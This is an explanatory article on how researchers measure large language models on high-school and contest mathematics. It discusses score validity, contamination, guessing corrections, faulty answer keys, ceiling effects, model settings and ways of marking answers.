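# Measuring large language models on high-school mathematics: what accuracy, logic and response-time scores can and cannot show

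## What these studies measure and what their scores are used to claim

A large language model ("model" for short) is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes its answer piece by piece. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on these models. Pupils use them for mathematics homework, companies build tutoring tools with them, and schools have to decide which of those tools to pay for. Researchers therefore test the models on school mathematics, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems and a scoring rule applied to every model. They then rank the models by total score.

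In a typical study, *Evaluation Report on Large Language Models Solving High School Mathematics Questions*, Zhu and Chen (2025) gave eight models questions from China's 2019 to 2023 college entrance examinations and scored the replies for accuracy, response time, "logic", "guidance" and creativity. They concluded that the results give a basis for choosing educational models, a claim that goes well beyond how the models performed on exam questions.

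These studies often report four scores. Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's final answer matches the answer key. A step score, which many studies call "logic" or "reasoning", is the mark a marker gives the written solution after judging it line by line or with a rubric (a list of criteria and the marks each can earn). Response time is the number of seconds from sending the problem to receiving the complete answer. A guidance score is a mark for how well a reply helps a pupil continue, rather than solving the problem for them.

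### One problem, four scores

An ordinary school exercise is to find the k for which x² − 6x + k = 0 has two equal roots. The roots are equal exactly when the discriminant, b² − 4ac, is zero. Here that means 36 − 4k = 0, so k = 9, and the left-hand side becomes (x − 3)².

Suppose one model gives a full solution: the discriminant must be zero, so 36 − 4k = 0 and k = 9. Another gives the pupil a hint to work out what the discriminant must equal when the two roots coincide, and to write it out for this equation.

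| Score | Full solution | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | Correct: 9 matches the key | Wrong: there is no answer to match |
| Step score | Full marks | Nothing to mark |
| Response time | 3 seconds, say | 2 seconds, say |
| Guidance score | Low: the pupil has nothing left to do | High: the pupil has a next step and must take it |

By final-answer accuracy the hint is a failure. For a pupil who is stuck halfway, it is probably the better reply.

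Accuracy and reasoning scores also differ in real results. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Jahin, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used a model judge (a language model that marks the output of another) to score eight models for accuracy, reasoning and clarity. On competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 67.6% for accuracy and 90.4% for reasoning. Some of that gap may come from lenient marking, and some from sound work with a slip at the end. *MATH 500* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, includes an example of such a slip. The problem asks for a sum of three trigonometric terms. The model correctly converts them to 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, but gives their total as about 8 instead of about 9, so its final answer is 11 instead of 12. A marker who reads the steps would give this reply most of the marks, but it gets none if only the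 final answer is checked.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested several ChatGPT models as both problem solvers and tutors. It found high-quality instructional support in 90% of the tutoring dialogues, but only 56.6% of the dialogues were entirely correct.

The scores' labels are also unreliable. Zhu and Chen's "logic" score combines how many extra prompts it took to steer a model from a wrong answer to the right one with how often the steering worked. Their "guidance" score is the change in a model's accuracy and speed when the prompt tells it to act as a mathematician, an exam candidate or a teacher. It does not measure how well the model guides pupils. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) instead splits every solution into small steps and codes each against a rubric that experts had checked. Both studies report on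 reasoning, but their numbers are hardly comparable.

### The claims between a score and a purchase

In educational testing, validity concerns what can be concluded from a score. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the American professional standards, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. By this definition, validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same exam can be valid for one purpose but not for another.

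Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, turned this into a working method. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he treats every use of a score as an argument whose premises somebody has to defend. His example is an algebra test that sends new college students either to calculus or to a remedial course. The argument assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra calculus requires, and that the cut-off is in the right place. It also assumes, though people rarely write this down, that the remedial course works and that students who pass the test would gain little from taking it. If the remedial course teaches nothing, even perfect marking doesn't justify the placement system. Kane advises looking for evidence where the argument is weakest, and warns that without the argument as a guide, people collect whatever evidence is easiest to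 get. For language models, the easiest evidence to get is accuracy on an exam.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, sorts the inferences drawn from test scores into scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. In a study of language models on school mathematics, these inferences are as follows.

Any claim based on these scores assumes that the scoring is correct, and Zhu and Chen's results give reason to doubt it. Their eight models got 10% to 20% of the multiple-choice questions right, but 70% to 95% of the long written problems. Blind guessing on a four-option question succeeds about 25% of the time. A marking fault is a much more likely explanation than models that can solve the longest problems but do worse than chance on multiple choice. The percentages also fit a set of 120 questions, which would give ERNIE-Speed-128K 53 correct answers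 when counted by question type but 43 when counted by difficulty. The two totals disagree for four of the eight models. Zhu and Chen also praise Spark-lite as one of the best models for accuracy, but rank it last in their own table.

The marks would hold on other problems of the kind (generalisation). Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, who carry Kane's approach over to machine learning, state this as a problem of estimation. If the reply to problem i earns a mark sᵢ of 1 or 0, the accuracy on n problems is

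(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

and the hope is that this number lies close to the expected mark on a fresh problem from the same population. They give three conditions that together suffice: the test problems are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in a model's training data, breaks independence from the model. A model that has met x² − 6x + k together with its answer can return 9 and still fail on x² − 10x + k, where k is 25.

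Accuracy scores are used to predict how well a model will tutor, which is an extrapolation from exam questions. An exam question is complete and correctly stated, but a pupil may bring working that contains a mistake, such as 36 + 4k = 0 and k = −9, and ask why the book has a different answer. The tutor has to find the sign error and then decide how much to reveal. A model that solves the original problem every time may or may not do this well, and the accuracy score does not measure it.

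The marks are also used to justify decisions, such as buying a tool. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the decision rule reflect what the decision-maker values, treat subgroups fairly and have no harmful effects on the wider system. As with Kane's remedial course, the purchase makes sense only if pupils learn more with the tool than with whatever else the money would have bought. Finding that out takes a trial with pupils.

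Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the conclusion can fail even if the others hold. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) checks Kane's four inferences for the benchmark scores behind a price index for AI services. Extrapolation passes, but scoring, the first inference, fails. Six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested worked differently for models released in different years, even after a correction for scores near the maximum. Leaked test questions could produce that pattern, but for seven of the ten benchmarks it was impossible to directly compare models from before and after the benchmark's publication.

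When a score does not support a claim, one option is to claim less. Freiesleben and Zezulka's example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture. When researchers rebuilt its test set with new pictures, the models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept the same order, so the results supported a claim about ranking but not about exact accuracy. Rankings on school mathematics may be less stable, which matters because a buyer often wants to know only which model is better. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that rankings are stable only among models that learned from the same data. Commercial language models did not, so a ranking of them needs its own evidence that it holds on different problems.

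### How often benchmark builders check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how the field handles these questions. The review began with 46,114 articles from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a model reduced them to 522. A team of 29 experts then reviewed those by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They coded each article for what its benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks and scoring it used, and what its authors concluded.

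Nearly every article had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27% took some of them that way. Exact matching of answers was by far the most common scoring method, used at least partly in 81%. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

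These figures are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also covers only papers by benchmark developers at large technical conferences. Studies that run a handful of models on an existing school exam mostly fall outside the review, so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

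Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, measure only that ability, sample problems that represent the task, admit the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and argue for the validity of the result. They apply these to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, which does fairly well. Its makers wrote new problems, tested them on human annotators and reported several runs, but did no error analysis. Models also score markedly lower on newly written problems of the same sort, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but are uneasy when readers treat it as a measure of "logical reasoning". School studies make the same leap when they report exam marks as scores for "logic".

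### Why a pupils' exam is a different test for a model

National examinations may not avoid these problems, because examiners spent decades refining them on pupils. When a pupil finds k = 9, a teacher can infer that the pupil knows what a root is, can substitute into a formula, and will probably manage the next equation too. These inferences work because the skills tend to occur together in people who have had the same lessons, but nobody has shown that they occur together in the same way in a language model.

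Sühr and colleagues make the general argument with the image of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. It may well display a number, and the number is not a pulse. The technical condition they want to see is measurement invariance. Write ξ for the ability a test is after and X for the answers. The test is invariant if the distribution of X, given ξ, is the same whichever group the test-taker belongs to. A simple version models the score on item i as

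Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where αᵢ is a fixed offset for the item, λᵢ is how strongly the item responds to the ability, and εᵢ is noise. Researchers can estimate α and λ once from pupils and once from models. If the values clearly differ, then equal marks do not indicate equal ability. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about personality tests, whose designers built them to tell people apart from other people.

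There are signs of such a difference in mathematics. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate classrooms of American pupils of varying proficiency, and used the simulated answers to predict how hard real pupils had found each question in a national assessment. Models that were weaker at mathematics made better predictions. Zhu and Chen's data point the same way, though the problems with the marking make them less reliable. Zhu and Chen grouped their questions by the share of real candidates who got them right, from more than 70% in the easiest band to fewer than 30% in the hardest. Spark-lite, whose totals are at least consistent with each other, got 10, 10, 12 and 9 out of 30 right from the easiest band to the hardest, so its accuracy barely changed with how hard candidates had found the questions.

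Exam setters also make allowances for people working by hand. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, an American competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Good AIME results would not predict results on problems with larger numbers, where models struggle.

How much these problems matter depends on the claim. The claim that a model has the mathematical ability of a top pupil requires measurement invariance, and the evidence for that is missing. Correct marking and a decent sample are enough, without measurement invariance, to support the claim that a model answers 95% of questions of a given type correctly, because that claim concerns only its replies. Most of what a school would want from an accuracy score is of this second kind. Problems arise when a report expresses the score as an exam grade, because readers then assume that whatever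 else they know about pupils who earn that grade also applies to the model.

### From hard problems to the ceiling

GSM8K and MATH (a collection of 12,500 competition problems) appeared in 2021 and were hard for the models of that time. In Jahin and colleagues' tests, seven of the eight models scored between 94% and 97% on GSM8K. On Vals AI's 500-problem version of MATH, the best model had reached 96.4% by January 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs that version on new models. This is a ceiling effect, in which most models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them.

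Contamination probably accounts for part of the rise, since both sets have been public for years, but it can't account for all of it. In *Assessment of Evolving Large Language Models in Upper Secondary Mathematics*, Setälä, Sikström and colleagues (2025) used successive sittings of the Finnish matriculation examination in advanced mathematics. GPT-4 scored 64 out of 120 in August 2023, and two models scored 120 in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 scored 118 on the autumn 2024 exam, which cannot have been in its training data because, according to the study, the model's knowledge ended in October 2023.

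Since then the best models have advanced so far beyond school mathematics that scores on school problems can no longer show the limits of their ability. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the news site Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after several independent checks.

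A low accuracy score is a good reason to reject a tool. Schools and tool makers often choose small models because they are cheap and fast, but some small models score well below the best ones. DeepSeek-1.5B, the smallest model that Jahin and colleagues tested, got 88% on multiple-choice high-school mathematics, where o1 and o3-mini got about 99%, and only 52% on formal logic. At 88%, if thirty pupils each asked one question, about three or four would get a wrong answer, and they are the people least able to notice. High scores don't help a buyer choose between the many tools that can all solve the problems. Setälä and colleagues call the models' ability to teach an open question. They would next test whether a model can spot a pupil's misconception, ask a useful question about it and withhold the solution for a while.

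## Choosing the problems

A score measures, at best, how well a model solves problems like the ones on the test. The choice of problems therefore limits what a study can conclude, and it begins with choosing a curriculum.

### Curriculum, topics and difficulty

"High-school mathematics" differs from country to country. *MathOdyssey* (Fang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) contains 387 new problems written by teachers, professors and researchers, of which 138 are at high-school level, 101 at university level and 148 at Olympiad level. The high-school group covers geometry, algebra and preparation for calculus. Calculus itself, probability and statistics count as university subjects, although pupils in many countries study all three at school. A Finnish teacher therefore could not use the high-school score to judge how well a model handles the calculus in the advanced course, and the average over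 all 387 problems mostly measures performance on university and Olympiad problems.

A real exam avoids this difficulty because an exam board has already set the syllabus. Researchers have used national exams from China, Finland, Korea and Kazakhstan, among others. In *Evaluating LLMs on Kazakhstan's mathematics exam for university admission*, Kadyrov, Abdrasilov and colleagues (2025) took 150 four-option questions from the 2024 exam and dropped 11 geometry questions that needed a diagram. They gave the other 139 to six models in Russian and told them to reply with a single letter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

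| Topic | Questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and equations | 38 | 57.9 | 55.3 | 97.4 | 100 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Functions and modelling | 34 | 58.8 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.1 | 100 |
| Geometry and vectors | 23 | 73.9 | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inequalities and systems | 30 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
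| Trigonometry | 14 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 139 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 100 |

(The article prints the question counts for geometry and inequalities the other way round, but the percentages only work with 23 and 30.)

Llama leads Claude by 18 points on functions and trails it by 30 on geometry, although their totals in the bottom row look equal. More questions on either topic would have favoured the model that leads on it. A total therefore means little without the topic mix, which should match the course the study is about. Scores for single topics also need care, because with only 14 trigonometry questions, one answer moves the score by 7 points.

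Kadyrov and colleagues also sorted the questions by the share of pupils likely to get them right: 80–90% for easy questions, 50–70% for moderate ones and 10–30% for hard ones. Claude scored 62%, 57% and 59% on the three groups, so the questions most pupils get wrong were hardly any harder for it than the rest. Spark-lite's scores varied just as little with difficulty in Zhu and Chen's study. Sampling by pupils' results is still the right way to keep a test faithful to the exam, but it doesn't guarantee any questions that are hard for a model, which can only be found by trying questions on models.

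### Exam questions and contest problems

Researchers who want hard questions usually turn to contests. In the American AIME, strong pupils who have qualified through an earlier contest get three hours to solve 15 problems. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is harder still. Contests suit this research because the organisers write a new set every year and check that the problems are original. But contests reward unexpected ideas and don't have to cover a course, as a school-leaving exam does.

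In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran more than 50 models on contests held in 2025, with four attempts per problem. The model rankings on the AIME, HMMT and CMIMC contests agreed closely, with rank correlations above 0.8. A model's rank on one contest is therefore a decent guide to its rank on similar contests, but not necessarily to its rank on a leaving exam.

### How much guessing adds

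On a multiple-choice question a model can be right without knowing the answer. If it knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, its expected score is

p + (1 − p)/m.

A model that knows 60% of the answers on a multiple-choice test and guesses the rest scores about 60 + 40/5 = 68% with five options per question, or 70% with four. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* explains, so blind guessing would add 0.04 of a percentage point. Guessing also narrows the gaps between models. If two models know 60% and 80% of the answers, they score about 68% and 84% on five-option questions, a gap of 16 points instead of 20.

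Solving the formula for p gives a score corrected for guessing, p = (m × score − 1)/(m − 1). This lowers Claude's 60.4% in the Kazakh study to 47%. The corrected figure is rough because guesses are seldom random. For example, one MathOdyssey question asks for the solutions of 15x² = 2x + 8 and offers four pairs of numbers. Anyone who remembers that the roots must multiply to −8/15 can rule out two pairs and has an even chance of guessing correctly between the others. Substituting each pair into the equation also finds the answer without solving it. Homework rarely comes with four candidate answers, so open questions are better for testing claims about homework.

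In the Kazakh study, the format probably lowered Claude's and Llama's scores more than guessing raised them. The other four are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before giving a visible answer, even if that answer is one letter. The versions of Claude and Llama used in the study had to name a letter almost immediately. Kadyrov and colleagues later gave the models a series of prompts, including one that asked for a step-by-step solution. Claude's score rose from 60% to 97.8%, so the first score was clearly a poor estimate of how much of the exam it could do. Llama stayed at 58.3% under the same prompts, but reached 83.5% when it could write code for an algebra program.

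### Diagrams and language

A model that got all 139 remaining questions right but failed the 11 diagram questions that were left out would score 93% on the full set, not 100%. The perfect geometry scores in the table cover only geometry questions that can be stated in words.

Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested models on diagrams with Math Kangaroo, a five-option contest aimed mainly at younger pupils. They turned each of 168 problems into one image that held the text, the figure and the options. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3%, or about 65% after the correction for guessing, although it was nearly perfect on AIME 2026, which people find much harder. Many of the models' errors came on problems that call for reasoning in the picture itself, where a description in words is little help. For a tool that lets pupils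 photograph their homework, this is a more useful result than the AIME score. (LiveK12Bench, another benchmark, has a setting that presents full pages as images.)

The Kazakh exam exists in Kazakh and in Russian, and Kadyrov and colleagues used only the Russian version. Their results extend the evidence beyond English, as they say, but not to Kazakh, a language in which models have had far less text to learn from. Scores can differ even between major languages. *AMO-Bench* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same 50 contest problems in English and in Chinese. The best reasoning models did about equally well in both. Several others did much worse in Chinese, so a school needs results in the language its pupils will type in.

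### Publication date and contamination

Exams and contests go online within days, often with worked solutions, and model developers train on text from the web, so test problems can contaminate the training data directly. Contamination can also be indirect, because a developer who tries several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has fitted the model to the test, even if no problem ever entered the training data.

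Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of a contest. Since one year's problems may be easier, they used human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. Suppose a pupil needed 45% to reach the top tenth in 2025 but only 40% in 2024. A model that scores 45% on the 2025 problems should then score about 40% on the 2024 ones. If it scores 60% instead, having seen the older problems before would explain the difference.

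On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than the yardstick predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

With only 30 problems a year, chance alone can easily move one model's score by 12 points, but it wouldn't move many models' scores in the same direction. A better objection is that all the models answered the same 30 problems, and the 2024 set may have suited them. The HMMT results make this less likely but don't quite rule it out, and a quirk of the problems is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference. But Balunovic and colleagues also report that reasoning models' performance on older contests carried over well to newer ones, so contamination inflated the scores of models that could do much of the mathematics without it.

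### New, altered and private problems

The most direct way to avoid testing a model on problems it has already seen is to use problems newer than the model. MathArena does this by running models within hours or days of a contest. Some overlap can remain, because contest setters sometimes reinvent old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found close matches already online for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most of these were among the easier problems, and the team judged that the overall results held.

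Even newly written problems can end up in training data once they are published. Fang and colleagues commissioned problems that the 2024 models they tested could not have seen, but then published them with full solutions, so later models may well have been trained on them. MathArena keeps adding new problems. Dekoninck and colleagues now draw most of its questions from recent research papers and issue new sets every month. They report that models do about as well on sets from after their release as on sets from before it, so contamination seems to matter little in this setting. A school study can't get a new exam every month, but it can use the latest sitting, print each model's release date next to the exam date, and keep scores on older exams separate.

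An easier defence is to alter old problems. In the best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned questions from GSM8K, the grade-school set, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed. They fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit being counted was smaller than average. Many readers took this as proof that language models could not reason.

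Those were the models of 2024. The best current ones do well even on questions that aren't variants of existing ones. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 90% and 97% on three consecutive monthly sets of research questions, so a changed number in a school problem should be a minor obstacle. A more revealing test is to change a problem so that it becomes false. In March 2026 Dekoninck and colleagues began altering true statements from research papers to make them false, then prompting models to prove them. At first, models regularly produced a "proof". By the autumn OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached the ceiling on that version, and on a harder set of false claims none of its 168 replies claimed a proof. The openly released models still score no better than a model that always declined to answer would. Recognising a false problem matters for pupils' use of these models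 because pupils sometimes copy a problem down wrongly.

Altering problems is an imperfect defence against memorisation. Balunovic and colleagues point out that a variant needs the same reasoning as the original, so a model that has memorised the method still benefits. A lower score on the variants doesn't prove memorisation either, because the new numbers may be harder to work with. Changing the 6 in the earlier equation, x² − 6x + k = 0, to a 7 changes the answer from 9 to 12.25, which makes a slip more likely whether or not the model has seen the original.

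The remaining option is to keep the problems private, as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam do with their very hard questions. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't check the results and that some companies may get access that others don't. Private sets are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions, though an exam board with a store of unused questions could do this far more cheaply. Privacy is also only partial, because testing a company's model usually means sending the company the questions. Kadyrov and colleagues couldn't print any of their questions because of confidentiality rules, but they still list overlap with training data as a possible reason for the near-perfect scores.

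### Wrong answer keys

Exam papers and benchmarks contain mistakes. The official answer may be wrong, a condition may be missing, or a question may have two defensible readings. How much these mistakes matter depends on how good the model is.

Suppose 2% of the answers in the key are wrong and never match the model's answers. A model that can solve 60% of the problems then scores 58.8%, and the faulty key accounts for about 3% of its lost marks. If the model can solve 99%, it scores 97%, and the key accounts for two thirds of the lost marks. At that level, a one-point gap between two models may only reflect how each happened to answer the questions with wrong keys. A contaminated model that had memorised the wrong answers would score highest.

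Selecting questions that models get wrong increases the share of flawed questions, because a question without a correct answer always passes the filter. In August 2025 Dekoninck and colleagues put together Apex, a set of contest problems that four leading models had failed on every one of four attempts. Late in the process they had 24 questions. When they checked these and the human solutions more thoroughly, they found that half had a flaw that explained why no model had "solved" them, and they kept only the other 12. The questions came from reputable contests, so the share of flawed ones was probably small before the selection.

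A small slip in wording can cause a reasonable answer to be marked wrong. Fang and colleagues print one of their Olympiad problems twice, with different wording. In one place, the problem is to find the smallest n such that any n "pairwise relatively prime" numbers from 1 to 2024 (no two share a factor greater than 1) must include a prime, and the answer is 16. In the other place, the words are "pairwise prime numbers". Someone who reads that as a set of primes would answer 1, since any set of primes contains a prime, and would lose the mark.

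The easiest check is to reread every question that the strongest models get wrong, starting with those where they agree on an answer that differs from the key. This finds only errors that lower a model's score. It misses questions where the key and the model give the same wrong answer, so it's worth rechecking a random sample of the answers marked correct as well.

### Harder problems as a way past the ceiling

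By 2026 the best models were close to full marks on the school contests, as they already were on GSM8K and MATH. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT 2026, and Dekoninck and colleagues retired the two contests from their active tests. Vals AI reports a top score of 98.13%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in *AIME* (2026), and no longer runs the test on new models. On a set of 30 problems, a score of 97% means missing about one, so a single faulty question could account for the whole gap to 100%.

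One response is to write harder problems. *AMO-Bench* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 of them, published in October 2025 by a team mostly from the Chinese company Meituan. People with experience of mathematical Olympiads wrote the problems and full solutions. At least three experts reviewed each problem without knowing who had written it, and the team searched existing benchmarks and the web for close matches. An expert had to judge each problem at least as hard as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and at least two leading models each had to get it wrong at least once in three attempts. Every problem has a final answer and needs no proof, so marking is mostly automatic. A hand check of 1,000 replies found the marking 99.2% accurate.

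The first AMO-Bench results covered 26 models, with 32 attempts per problem. GPT-5 scored highest at 52.4%, and most models scored below 40%. The set again showed clear differences between models. Liu and colleagues, who published the updated version, compared six leading models on several tests. The six scored between 95.4% and 99.6% on a 500-problem selection from MATH, and between 36.8% and 52.4% on AMO-Bench.

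The updated version, from July 2026, covers 36 models. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 63.1%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with 60.3%. The ranking is still imprecise because there are only fifty problems, and GPT-5.1, with 56.4%, could belong anywhere from 1st to 13th place. Wizwand's score collection, *Mathematical Reasoning on AMO-Bench (accuracy)* (2026), adds scores from May 2026, including 58.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That model is about a seventh the size of the Qwen3 model that scored 47.8% in 2025. Progress in training probably explains most of the gain, but the problems and their solutions had been public for seven months by then, so the 2026 scores are weaker evidence than the first ones.

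According to the paper's subtitle, language models "still struggle" in high-school contests. That describes 2025 models on problems chosen because such models failed them. GPT-5.5 has since scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, whereas the best model available before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on that year's problems. Scores on Apex, a set of problems that no leading model could solve in August 2025, had reached 80% by 2026. A harder set makes the differences between models visible again for perhaps a year.

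For anyone interested in schools, a more basic objection is that problems this hard no longer represent the curriculum. Of the 50 AMO-Bench problems, only 5 are geometry, while 21 are number theory or combinatorics, neither of which is among the five topic groups of the Kazakh exam. Liu and colleagues checked 69 failed attempts by hand and found that the model had most often listed cases by brute force (18), chosen a poor strategy (12) or misread the conditions (11). Only 4 failed because of calculation errors. They conclude that the models mostly had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it to an unfamiliar problem. Ordinary homework seldom demands that kind of originality, so a score of 50% on AMO-Bench doesn't imply that a model will get half of a pupil's trigonometry wrong.

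Models might still rank in the same order on easier problems, even if their scores on hard ones don't carry over. The six models that Liu and colleagues compare come in a similar order on AMO-Bench and on the much easier MATH problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But six models is a very small sample, and the gaps between them don't carry over. GPT-5 and Meituan's own LongCat-Flash-Thinking both score 99.2% on the MATH selection, while GPT-5 leads by 9 points on AMO-Bench. That lead reflects a real difference in mathematical ability, but it doesn't matter to a school that wants help with quadratics.

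Once several models score 98% on a well-checked leaving exam, testing the same syllabus in less convenient forms is more likely to reveal the differences that matter to pupils. Examples include a photographed page with a diagram, a question in Kazakh, or a problem the pupil has copied down wrongly. For a study aimed at schools, AMO-Bench is mostly the wrong way to distinguish between these models.

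## Running the models and marking the final answers

The same model can get very different scores on the same problems, as Claude did on the Kazakh exam when the prompt changed. A score describes a model under particular settings, so a study has to fix those settings before the first question and print them with the results:

- the exact model version and the dates of the test
- whether the questions went through a chat application or a programming interface
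- the full prompt, and whether each problem got a new chat
- the reasoning setting and any limit on the length of a reply
- access to a calculator, code or web search
- the number of attempts at each problem
- the rule for marking the answers

### What the settings change

A product name isn't enough to identify a model. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT had a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router choosing between them for each question. Smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached the usage limit, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Researchers can also send questions from their own software through a programming interface, for which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* listed three model sizes and a reasoning setting that went down to "minimal". A row labelled "GPT-5" in a results table could refer to any of these models or settings.

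The programming interface gives researchers more control than the chat application, which makes a test easier to repeat. The chat application is closer to what pupils use, but the company can change it at any time, and the researcher often can't tell which model replied. Earlier messages in a chat also remain part of the model's input. If a researcher corrects one answer and then asks a similar question, the model can use the correction, so each problem needs a new chat.

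Reasoning takes time and costs money, and many products let the user or the company reduce it. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) compares models with reasoning on and off. One of them, a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, scored 83.8% on 500 MATH problems with reasoning and 68.6% without. It used about 5,400 tokens (units of text, often a short word or part of one) per problem with reasoning and 1,400 without. Even on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, its score fell 13 points when reasoning was off. A tight limit on reply length can also lower scores, because a model that reaches the limit before finishing never gives an answer.

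A model that can run code can use a program to do the arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% on AIME 2025 without tools and 100% with Python, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Breakthrough Coding and Agentic AI Capabilities*. OpenAI warns against directly comparing AIME scores obtained with and without tools, but a table of each company's best score will probably mix the two.

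The wording of the prompt matters a lot when it determines whether the model works through the problem, as it did for Claude on the Kazakh exam. Adding study material seems to matter less. A student-run experiment tested three older chat models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, using five prompting styles: the problem alone, or the problem after a study guide, past AIME problems with answers, the same past problems with full solutions, or Olympiad problems with solutions. None of the added material improved scores significantly, and repeating the test twice changed the totals by at most one problem. But with only 60 problems, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. All the problems for a given style also went through one chat, so earlier problems and replies may have affected later answers.

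Even with all of this fixed, replies vary because a model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on different computer clusters moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points.

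One of the small DeepSeek models averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten runs. On 500 MATH problems, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The developers of OpenRS, a family of models built on this model, had reported gains of 10% to 15% on contest problems, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain when they repeated the tests. They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. The score of a model that solves nearly every problem will vary less because it is already close to the maximum.

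### Three ways to mark an answer

A marking program first has to find the final answer in the reply, which can be difficult. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the extraction method alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. It helps to tell the model to put its answer alone on the last line.

The program then compares the answer with the key in one of three ways. Exact matching compares the characters. Symbolic equivalence treats both answers as mathematical expressions and checks whether their difference is zero, as it is for 0.5 and 1/2. Model judging gives a language model the question, the key and the reply, and uses it to classify whether the answers agree. The table shows the likely verdict from each method.

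| Key | Reply | Exact match | Symbolic equivalence | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 9 | k = 9 | Wrong | Right, if the program removes "k =" | Right |
| 12 cm | 12 | Wrong | Depends on how the program treats units | Depends on its instructions |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Wrong | Usually wrong | Right |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Wrong | Right, if the program tolerates an error of 1 in 10,000 | Usually wrong |
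| (x − 3)², for "factorise x² − 6x + 9" | x² − 6x + 9 | Wrong | Right | Usually wrong |

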